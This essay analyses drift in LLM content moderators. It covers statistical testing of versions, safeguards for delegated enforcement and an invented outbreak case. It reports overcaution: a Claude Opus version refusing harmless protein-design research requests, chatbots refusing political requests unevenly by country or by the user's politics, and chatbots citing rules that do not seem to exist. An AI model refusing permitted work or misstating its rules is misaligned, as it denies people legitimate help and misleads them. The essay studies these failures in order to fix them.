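Auditors may also lose the ability to check an earlier result. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared political answers from two releases of xAI's Grok, in February and July 2026, and found that both the answers and the users who received them had changed. Nobody can repeat the February half because Grok 3 is no longer available. Researchers who study abusive language will soon lose their most common measuring tool in the same way. Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, will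 close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that Perspective's scores had already varied enough over time to change how models ranked.

### Testing two versions on the same posts

A platform can do much better than an outside auditor, because it has the prompts, the thresholds and real posts. It needs a fixed test set, a preserved collection of posts with agreed answers that it runs through every version of the system:

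1. Collect the posts and agree on the right answer for each under the approved policy.
2. Run the current version twice, to see how often it disagrees with itself.
3. Run the current and proposed versions on the same posts, with the settings that the live system will use.
4. Sort the disagreements by topic, viewpoint and language.
5. Have people judge a sample of them without knowing which version flagged each post.
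6. Keep the results with copies of both prompts, the examples, the thresholds and the model versions.

The choice of test posts matters most. The Bluesky researchers' mix of random posts, restricted posts, close lookalikes and posts from reliable organisations is a good template. A test set for a moderator of election falsehoods also needs plenty of lawful posts that resemble violations, such as complaints about postal voting, jokes about polling dates, posts that quote a hoax to debunk it, and true reports of a closed polling station. A random sample will contain few of these, and any widening of what the moderator treats as a violation would show up in them first. The set should also include pairs of posts that are identical except for the party they criticise.

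Running the current version twice on the same posts measures its noise. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer on a second attempt 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. At those rates, 2,000 posts would produce 56 or 140 disagreements with no change to the system.

Kaplan also found a good reason to test a moderator with exactly the settings it uses live. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice. The harm from the training appeared when he switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. His questions covered matters such as self-interest and harmful requests, not moderation, but platforms also shorten a model's reasoning to save money, so a test with full reasoning might miss errors that users see every day.

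Zhang and Yang suggest a cheaper check before a new model judges anything important. Using about 200 calls on known cases, a tester checks, in order, whether the scores still distinguish between items, whether the items' ranking has changed, and whether all the scores have moved up or down. If the scores have only moved up or down together, a new threshold can fix the problem. If the ranking has changed, the tester has to score everything again. If the scores no longer distinguish between items, the platform should not use the model.

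Even the fuller test is affordable for a moderator. Running 2,000 posts 20 times each through Gemini 3.5 would cost about $490 at the highest price the Bluesky researchers paid for the model.

### Counting the disagreements

Suppose a platform runs two versions on 2,000 test posts and gets these results:

| | New version flags | New version leaves up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 170 | 30 | 200 |
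| Old version leaves up | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |
| Total | 260 | 1,740 | 2,000 |

The new version flags 60 more posts than the old one. McNemar's test shows whether that could easily be chance. It ignores the 1,880 posts on which the versions agree, because those say nothing about which version is stricter. If neither were stricter, each of the 120 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and about 60 would fall on each side. The test squares the gap between the two sides and divides by the number of disagreements:

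$$\frac{(90-30)^2}{90+30} = \frac{3600}{120} = 30$$

Chance alone produces a result above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a result as high as 30 less than one time in ten million. The new version is stricter on these posts.

Comparing the number of disagreements in each direction also helps distinguish drift from most random noise. A model that gives inconsistent decisions on 7% of posts could produce 120 disagreements without any update, but those should split about evenly between the two directions rather than 90 to 30.

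If only 12 of the disagreements were in Welsh and they split nine to three, the proportions would be the same as in the full set, but the result would be 36/12 = 3, which could easily be chance. A platform that wants to protect speakers of a less common language therefore has to include more of their posts than a random sample would supply.

The test does not show whether the new version is better. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 requests about protein design. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 more requests than 4.6 and accepted none that 4.6 had refused. But 21 of the 23 were harmless research requests, and none came from the most dangerous group, because the earlier versions had already refused every request in it.

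People therefore have to judge the disagreements. Suppose reviewers check all 120 and find that 27 of the 90 new flags were correct, as were 12 of the 30 flags that the new version dropped. Overall, the new version caught 15 more violations but produced 45 more false positives. If most of the wrongly flagged posts complain about postal voting, the moderator has begun to shift from flagging false polling dates to flagging political opinion. Reviewers should also check some posts on which the versions agree, because both may be making the same mistake.

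### Separating the causes

A fixed test set shows how the system changed but not how users did. Suppose the share of live posts that a platform flags rises from 1.0% to 1.8% in a year when it changed both the model and the prompt. Its filter and threshold stayed the same. Staff can replace one thing at a time and measure the flag rate after each step:

| Posts | Model | Prompt | Flag rate | Increase |
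|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 1.0% | |
| New | Old | Old | 1.3% | 0.3 points from content |
| New | New | Old | 1.4% | 0.1 points from the model |
| New | New | New | 1.8% | 0.4 points from the prompt |

The new prompt wording caused half of the increase, so whoever approved it has the most to explain. Even if an engineer was only trying to make the prompt clearer, the change is drift unless the platform's leaders openly decided to cover more kinds of post.

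The 0.3 points from content may reflect more violations, or more permitted posts of the kind the old system already flagged by mistake. People have to judge a sample of the new posts to find out which.

The order of substitution can change how the increase is divided. Suppose staff change the prompt before the model, and the old model with the new prompt flags 1.6% of the new posts. The prompt then accounts for 0.3 points and the model for 0.2. This can happen if the new prompt bans "misleading" claims and the new model applies that word more broadly than the old one did. Part of the increase then occurs only when both change, so no calculation can assign it to either one alone. Staff could average the two orders, which gives 0.35 points to the prompt and 0.15 to the model, but reporting both results is more informative.

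Detecting small differences also takes a large sample. In 10,000 posts, the 0.1 percentage points from the model amount to ten posts. Since both models judged the same posts, staff can use McNemar's test again to check whether the difference could be noise.

The method requires access to the old model. A platform that downloads an open model can keep a copy, but one that rents a model may lose access when the supplier retires it. A renting platform should at least run both versions on live posts for a few weeks before the switch, because it can't compare them once the old one is gone.

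### When the test set or the flag rate misleads

Test sets become outdated as people invent new slang and hoaxes. A set from 2024, for example, contains nothing about the 2026 midterms. *Hatevolution* (2025) found that language models' scores for detecting hate speech varied considerably with the year of the material. An answer can also go out of date when the facts change, as with claims about the origin of Covid-19. If staff adjust the prompt until the system passes, the system may get better at the test without getting better at moderation. The test posts could also end up in a new model's training data.

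Replacing the old set would solve this but prevent comparison with earlier versions of the moderator. A platform can instead keep a fixed core, add a new batch every few months, and run the current version of the moderator on each batch before the next update. It should date every answer and record which version of the policy the answer follows. Some batches should stay hidden from the people who write the prompts.

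The flag rate can also mislead by staying the same while the targets change. Suppose a platform flags 1,000 posts a week, of which 800 give false voting dates and 200 complain about the vote count. A year later it still flags 1,000, but 300 give false dates and 700 complain about the count. McNemar's test would miss this change too if, on the same set of posts, the old version alone flagged 60 false dates and the new version alone flagged 60 complaints, because equal numbers give a result of zero. Staff would notice only if they read the posts on which the versions disagreed, or saw that the versions disagreed far more often than the old version disagrees with itself when run twice on the same posts.

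Real data show similar patterns. *DriftGuard* (2026) tracked a collection of online comments over time. The share that attacked people's identity rose by about three percentage points, and the model became more likely to miss toxic comments, but the share it labelled toxic barely changed. In the AI Watchman study, DeepSeek refused 31.4% of pages on sensitive Chinese topics in English and 30.5% in Chinese. Despite the similar rates, the English refusals more often concerned free speech and liberalism, while the Chinese refusals more often concerned the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

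Totals can also hide differences between the people affected. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models the same political questions from users with different invented biographies. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of the questions when the user seemed conservative, against 3.1% for the comparison group. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that models refused 14% of requests for material criticising the authorities in permissive countries and 34% in restrictive ones. Both studies tested chatbots' answers, so they don't show that moderators treat posts this way. A platform can test its own moderator with pairs of posts that differ only in the country or the author's biography.

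## Writing safeguards for delegated moderation

A platform that has delegated enforcement to a language model still decides what the rule covers, who may change it and who checks the results. The experience of government units and platforms suggests nine safeguards for those decisions. In the table, "tested" means a government or company has used the safeguard and left some record of what happened, which is much weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

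| Safeguard | Failure it answers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose with named exclusions | CISA's work spread from elections to many kinds of rumour | Partly tested |
| Mildest action that suffices | Facebook removed one side of an open question | Tested, with poor results for labels |
| Approval and publication of wider scope | British analysts recorded criticism that was outside their remit | Partly tested for public rules, proposed for prompts and models |
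| Public register of government requests | Pressure on Facebook came to light years later | Proposed for informal requests |
| Human review by risk and at random | A model's wrong flags can outnumber its correct ones | Tested |
| Reasons and a workable appeal | Users lose permitted posts | Tested |
| Outside audit with data access | Inspectors assessed DHS without analysing the posts | Partly tested |
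| Authority to suspend a rule | Facebook's ban on "man-made" claims lasted 107 days | Proposed |
| Expiry date | Britain's temporary cell became permanent | Tested |

An invented outbreak shows how the safeguards work together. On 1 March, a disease called river fever starts to spread. Videos tell patients to drink diluted bleach or swallow 20 tablets of a cattle dewormer, which the health authority considers unsafe for people at any dose. Hospitals are treating people for poisoning, and a platform that moderates with a rented language model wants to act that day.

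### A narrow purpose with named exclusions

The platform's leaders approve this rule:

> Remove posts that tell people to treat or prevent river fever by swallowing a substance in a way the health authority has found poisonous. Leave up news reports, satire, personal experience, discussion of research and criticism of officials, unless the post also tells people to take the substance in that way.

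The exclusions matter as much as the ban because, without them, the prompt would not distinguish a dangerous instruction from an angry post about the people managing the outbreak.

Meta's written pandemic rule was narrow, requiring both a public health emergency and a risk of imminent physical harm. In practice, the company worked from its list of about 80 claims. According to the Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023), some were specific, such as the claim that distancing orders were a way to install 5G equipment. Others were broad, such as the claim that distancing does not help prevent the spread of the virus. A model told to remove the broad claim could easily remove a researcher's post comparing studies of distancing.

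Outsiders can dispute each item on a list, but the list goes out of date as soon as somebody invents another cure. A principle covers the new cure immediately but leaves more to the model's interpretation. The river fever rule uses a principle tied to the health authority's findings, which a reviewer can look up.

A narrow rule will miss some real dangers. Meta's list included claims that hospitals kill patients to sell their organs. A similar rumour about river fever could keep a dying person at home, but it doesn't recommend any substance, so the rule wouldn't cover it. The leaders could write a second rule for such rumours or accept the gap, but they should not let the model stretch the first rule to cover them.

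People who sell false cures will also learn the exclusions and present their advertisements as personal experience. The last clause of the rule catches the obvious cases, but some advertisements will get through.

### Choosing the mildest action that works

Some people argue that falsity alone should never justify removal, because official views of what is true can change and a false post that stays up can attract a correction that other readers learn from. They also object that a power to remove anything false covers every subject. Meta partly accepted this argument in its health rule, which also required a risk of physical harm.

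However, physical harm is too narrow a test for some subjects. A false polling date can stop someone from voting without injuring anybody. Slow harms are harder to write rules for. A rumour that puts parents off a vaccine may contribute to an outbreak a year later, but a rule against anything that might lower vaccination would also cover honest arguments about side effects. Removal is easiest to defend when the rule names a specific harm and the post could cause it before a correction arrives.

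The milder options performed badly during the pandemic. Meta told the Oversight Board that fact-checkers could not review the overwhelming majority of posts in their queue, and it did not let them review politicians' posts. It also put general labels, with links to official information, on posts about Covid-19. People clicked on these labels less often the more of them they saw, and Meta found that the labels had no detectable effect on whether people read or shared fact-checked misinformation. The company apparently didn't know how much demotion reduced the number of people who saw a post, and users could not appeal demotions.

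These results are a good reason to remove posts that tell people to drink bleach, since a viewer could be poisoned within the hour, but a poor reason to remove a post claiming that garlic soup cures river fever. The platform could leave that post up, add a specific correction for a random half of its viewers, and compare what the two groups share. This test would take few resources and would show whether a correction written for one claim works better than Meta's general labels did.

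### Approving and publishing changes of scope

An engineer can reword a prompt in minutes, so permission to edit the prompt should not include permission to widen its scope. On the invented platform, engineers may correct or narrow the wording if they log the change. Only named leaders may widen the scope, and the platform then publishes the old text, the new text, the date and the reason.

Meta published its list of banned Covid-19 claims but kept no log of changes, although it added, amended and removed claims between March 2020 and October 2022. The Oversight Board recommended a log so that users could see what had changed and challenge it. However, people can use the exact wording of published rules to write posts that evade them. A platform can reasonably keep its thresholds and its defences against prompt injection secret, but not the kinds of speech it removes.

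Requiring strict approval might also leave people unprotected in an emergency. People from several regions told the board that politicians, religious leaders and influencers had spread dangerous claims faster than fact-checkers could respond. Some argued that while many people were dying, it was better to err on the side of saving lives. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy group, pointed out that access to reliable health information differs greatly between countries. The board accepted that Meta could not consult widely about each claim at the height of the crisis.

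This is a strong argument for acting before consultation, but it doesn't justify acting without a record. On 9 March, videos begin telling people to inhale petrol fumes, but the river fever rule covers only swallowing. That afternoon, two leaders take an hour to approve adding "or inhaling" to the rule. The platform publishes the change in the evening, and doctors review it within a week.

A model upgrade can widen the rule even if no one edits it. In April the platform's supplier announces it will retire the current model. Staff run the old and new models on a fixed test set, and the new one removes 34 posts that the old one left up. Of these, 26 are jokes about the health minister recommending ginger tea on television. Because the written rule excludes satire, staff don't have to debate what the leaders meant to see that the new model has widened it. They revise the prompt and test again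 before switching models.

Neumann and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot guarantee how a model will behave, so approval should depend on test results as well as the prompt's wording. The main practical obstacle is the supplier's timetable. If the supplier withdraws the old model before the new one passes its tests, the platform has to send the affected posts to human reviewers or knowingly enforce a wider rule. A contract that guarantees several months' notice would help.

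### Keeping government requests out of the prompt

The public learned about the White House's messages to Facebook from lawsuits and a congressional committee, long after the decisions those messages may have influenced. The 2026 consent decrees bind only a few American agencies, so a platform that wants to show its independence from other governments needs to keep its own record of their messages.

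In 2023, the Oversight Board advised Meta to publish government requests about Covid-19, broken down by agency and by whether Meta accepted them. In its 2026 study of chatbots, the Board similarly recommended that AI companies disclose government requests that affect a model's output at any stage, from training to use. A platform that rents its model needs both kinds of disclosure, because a government could put pressure on the platform or the model's supplier.

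On 20 March the invented health ministry asks the platform to ban "false claims that undermine confidence in the ministry's response" and attaches 50 posts. In 47, people accuse the ministry of hiding deaths or buying too few hospital beds. In the other three, people say the ministry is concealing a cure and tell readers to drink bleach.

The staff record the request and refuse the new wording, which would cover speech that the rule explicitly excludes. They put the 50 posts through the usual process, without telling the model who reported them or why. The platform removes three posts because they recommend bleach, and the users who posted them may repeat the accusation without that recommendation. The register lists one refused rule change and 50 reported posts, three of which were removed.

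One precaution is to keep the ministry's letter from the model, which might otherwise treat it as an instruction or judge a borderline post more harshly because a ministry had complained. Nobody seems to have tested this precaution in content moderation.

Refusing the ministry would not remove a bias the model already had. Some chatbots in the Oversight Board's study declined to write flyers against Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles. The board could not determine why. Testing the platform's own model with paired posts about different countries' ministries would show whether it is similarly inconsistent.

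A register also has drawbacks. Officials with a genuine warning about a foreign operation may hesitate to send it if the details will become public, and a list of reported posts would draw attention to those posts. The platform could publish totals every month and hold back sensitive details for a fixed period. Phone calls from officials to executives are harder to deal with, because the register will contain only what staff enter. An auditor might find some omissions by comparing rule changes with executives' calendars.

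### Deciding what people review

Organisations that advise platforms disagree about how much work to leave to people. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, makes eight recommendations. York and McSherry want automation to help moderators, not replace them. They cite leaked Meta documents reporting that software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This is presumably the share of deletions that were mistakes, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most of the Arabic content on the platform.

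CyberWell, a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, is more hopeful about AI. In its October 2026 reply to the Oversight Board's call for evidence on moderation by LLMs, it argued that AI could reduce human error by judging posts in context instead of matching them against lists of slurs. Its examples are mostly of hate that moderators miss, such as a juice box emoji that stands for Jews. The board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry but had not done so by early December.

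| Source | Role of people | Appeals | Checks on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Has asked for evidence on when a case should go to a person | Has asked for evidence on how they should work | Regular audits and published test results |
| York and McSherry | Automation assists them | People decide promptly | Audits for bias, including audits of suppliers |
| CyberWell | They take complex cases, especially after violence | Platforms report on them | Tests of dialect, slang and irony; published error rates |
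| Meta | AI goes first where it wins in Meta's tests | People decide those about disabled accounts | Comparison with expert reviewers, then monitoring |

Critics sometimes underrate the case for LLMs. Thousands of contractors will read a rule in different ways, and even the people who designed the Bluesky study often disagreed about hard cases. A model can apply the same text to every post and give every user an explanation. It can also spare people from viewing disturbing material all day. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describes human review as vital for understanding context but also costly, difficult to scale and often psychologically harmful.

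Consistency is a disadvantage when the model is wrong. If one of 100 moderators misreads the river fever rule, the mistake affects about 1% of decisions, whereas a model's misreading affects every post of that kind. But a single repeated mistake is easier to find and correct than a hundred different ones, if somebody is looking for it.

The platform therefore needs people to review two sets of posts. In March it removes 40,000 posts and can do 5,000 human checks. It uses 4,000 checks on posts where a mistake is likely or would matter most, such as those that mention officials, scored close to the threshold, or are in a language the model handled badly in tests. It uses the other 1,000 on posts picked at random from all its removals. If 90 of those were removed wrongly, the error rate is about 9%, plus or minus just under two percentage points, and the platform has probably removed about 3,600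 posts by mistake. It can't estimate this from the 4,000 risky posts, because staff chose them for being difficult.

Missed violations are harder to count. Meta estimated that, over three weeks in March 2022, about 0.1% of American views of Covid-19 posts on Facebook were of content that broke its misinformation and harm rules. Reviewers who checked 1,000 random views of Covid-19 posts would find about one violation. To learn much about what the model misses, they would have to sample more heavily from posts that another tool had flagged as suspicious.

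A post's risk rating should depend on its content and likely audience, not on the author's value to the company. Meta's cross-check programme gave extra human review to listed accounts, many of which belonged to celebrities, politicians and large companies. The Oversight Board found that prominent people were often the ones spreading misinformation, and that the extra review delayed enforcement against them. If a famous singer recommends bleach as a treatment for river fever, the post should go to the front of the review queue.

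### Giving reasons and a workable appeal

In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal a mistaken ban only through more AI. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. A second model may also repeat the first one's mistake, especially if both use the same prompt.

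In the Oversight Board's study, chatbots confidently cited rules that did not seem to exist, so automatic explanations don't solve the problem. The platform should use ordinary software to record the sentence of the rule applied, the model and prompt versions, the score, and any outside source the model consulted. It should then give users the sentence and the source, both of which they can dispute.

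In the river fever case, a pharmacist quotes one of the videos and warns that 20 tablets can stop a person's breathing. The model removes the post. The notice cites the ban on telling people to swallow a poisonous substance, and the pharmacist replies that the post says the opposite. A reviewer restores the post the next day and adds it to the test set.

York and McSherry want human moderators to decide all appeals. A company of Meta's size could easily afford this for Covid-19 removals if users appealed against a tenth of them, though platforms may object to the cost. Meta made 27 million such removals, or about 930,000 a month, so at five minutes per appeal the work would fill about 50 full-time jobs. Covering all appeals would take more staff because Meta's other rules produce many more removals, and reviewers would need to know many languages.

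A smaller platform could let a model grant appeals but require a person to reject them. Users with an obvious case would get their posts back quickly, and software could not both remove a post and reject the appeal. But spammers would learn which appeals get the model to restore a post. Appeals also help only the users who file them, as figures under the Digital Services Act suggest, so the platform still needs its random sample.

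### Opening the system to outside audit

Inspectors who examined DHS and the GEC learned little about speech because they checked strategies and stated purposes. An auditor of an AI moderator would need to see the removed posts, a sample of those left up, each version of the prompt, the test results and the register of requests.

In 2023, even the Oversight Board said that a lack of data had made it harder to assess Meta's Covid-19 rules. It asked for quarterly figures on misinformation by country and language, researcher access to non-public data, and the preservation of CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. A company that provides access voluntarily can end it when the findings become inconvenient or the tool becomes expensive.

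The board's access to Meta's LLM system is confidential, but its co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, have urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Confidential access may produce better advice, but until the board publishes its findings, outsiders have to trust both Meta and the board.

Auditors can have interests of their own. CyberWell reports antisemitic posts to platforms as a trusted partner and is developing moderation datasets and tools, so it knows a lot about coded hate. But if it were a platform's only auditor, it might notice missed hate much more readily than wrongly removed speech. The river fever platform therefore tells its auditors to report missed dangers and wrongful removals separately.

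Giving researchers access to data poses a serious privacy risk, since users may have deleted posts about their own illnesses. Researchers can work on a secure system and export only totals, as Meta has allowed for some of its data. A law could guarantee access, but it might also let officials influence the rules. York and McSherry urge policymakers not to dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression. A law that required access to data but left the rules to the platform would respect that limit.

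### Suspending a rule when the science changes

On 6 May, doctors at two hospitals report that a small dose of the worming drug is safe and shortens river fever by two days. The health authority says it will need three weeks to revise its advice. Until then, the rule still requires the model to remove posts that recommend the small dose.

Regular reviews would not be quick enough. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta hold reassessments every three or six months and give the public a way to challenge an item. A three-month review would have ended Facebook's ban on saying that Covid-19 was man-made only 18 days sooner, and a six-month review would have come after Facebook had already lifted it. Meta told the board that it had changed its position on at least two claims, this one and one about the disease's mortality rate.

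Meta did not try the proposal. In *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, its reply to the board's policy advisory opinion (PAO), it declined to review the claims individually because the global emergency had ended. It preferred its existing consultations to a more expensive process for public comments. But it agreed to explain that "false" means false according to the best evidence available when it last reviewed the policy.

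A platform that accepts that definition commits to acting when the evidence changes. The river fever platform lets a named duty officer from outside the moderation team suspend part of a rule. After consulting a medical adviser, the officer stops moderators from removing posts about the small dose but leaves the ban on 20 tablets in place. The leaders must confirm or reverse the decision within seven days. The officer can narrow the rule quickly this way, but widening it still requires the leaders' approval.

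The platform also has to deal with the 6,000 posts about the drug that it had already removed. Judging them again with Gemini 3.5 would cost about $75 at the highest price the Bluesky researchers paid, and people could then check the posts marked for restoration. Human moderators would have needed weeks to do the same work, so an LLM makes this safeguard more practical.

A duty officer could make a serious mistake. A company that sells the drug might promote a weak or fraudulent study, and some patients might take the drug before anyone exposed the study. The medical adviser and the seven-day limit reduce that risk but don't eliminate it. The alternative, to keep deleting accurate posts about a treatment while an agency rewrites its advice, could also lead to deaths.

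### Letting emergency rules expire

The leaders approved the river fever rule for 90 days, so it ends on 30 May unless they renew it. EFF asked for a similar limit on automated moderation in 2020, warning that "protocols adopted in times of crisis often persist when the crisis is over". EFF now regards such moderation as a permanent feature of platforms.

Meta's health rule included a condition for ending it. Meta ended its worldwide removals after the global emergency ended in May 2023, on the basis of that condition, so an outside trigger can work. But the emergency had lasted more than three years, and a 90-day limit would have made Meta's leaders reconsider the list of banned claims about a dozen times.

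Fixed expiry dates can be crude. The whole of GEC closed on its expiry date, including work that critics had not objected to. An outbreak can also return a week after a rule lapses, so the platform can keep the approved text ready for its leaders to readopt within an hour. Repeated renewal can become a formality, so the leaders can renew the river fever rule only after reading the error rate from the random sample and the current evidence for each banned treatment.

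By late May few people have river fever, and the leaders let the rule lapse. Examples, filters and later training can preserve the rule's effects even after it is deleted from the prompt, so the staff also remove the emergency examples and keep the 40,000 decisions from March out of the training data for other rules. They then run 200 posts that had broken the rule through the live system.

The platform still removes posts that tell people to drink bleach, because it has a permanent rule against instructions for poisoning. But the system also holds back 11 posts about the small dose of the worming drug. Staff trace the problem to the program that selects posts for the model, which an engineer had set in March to hide anything containing the drug's name.
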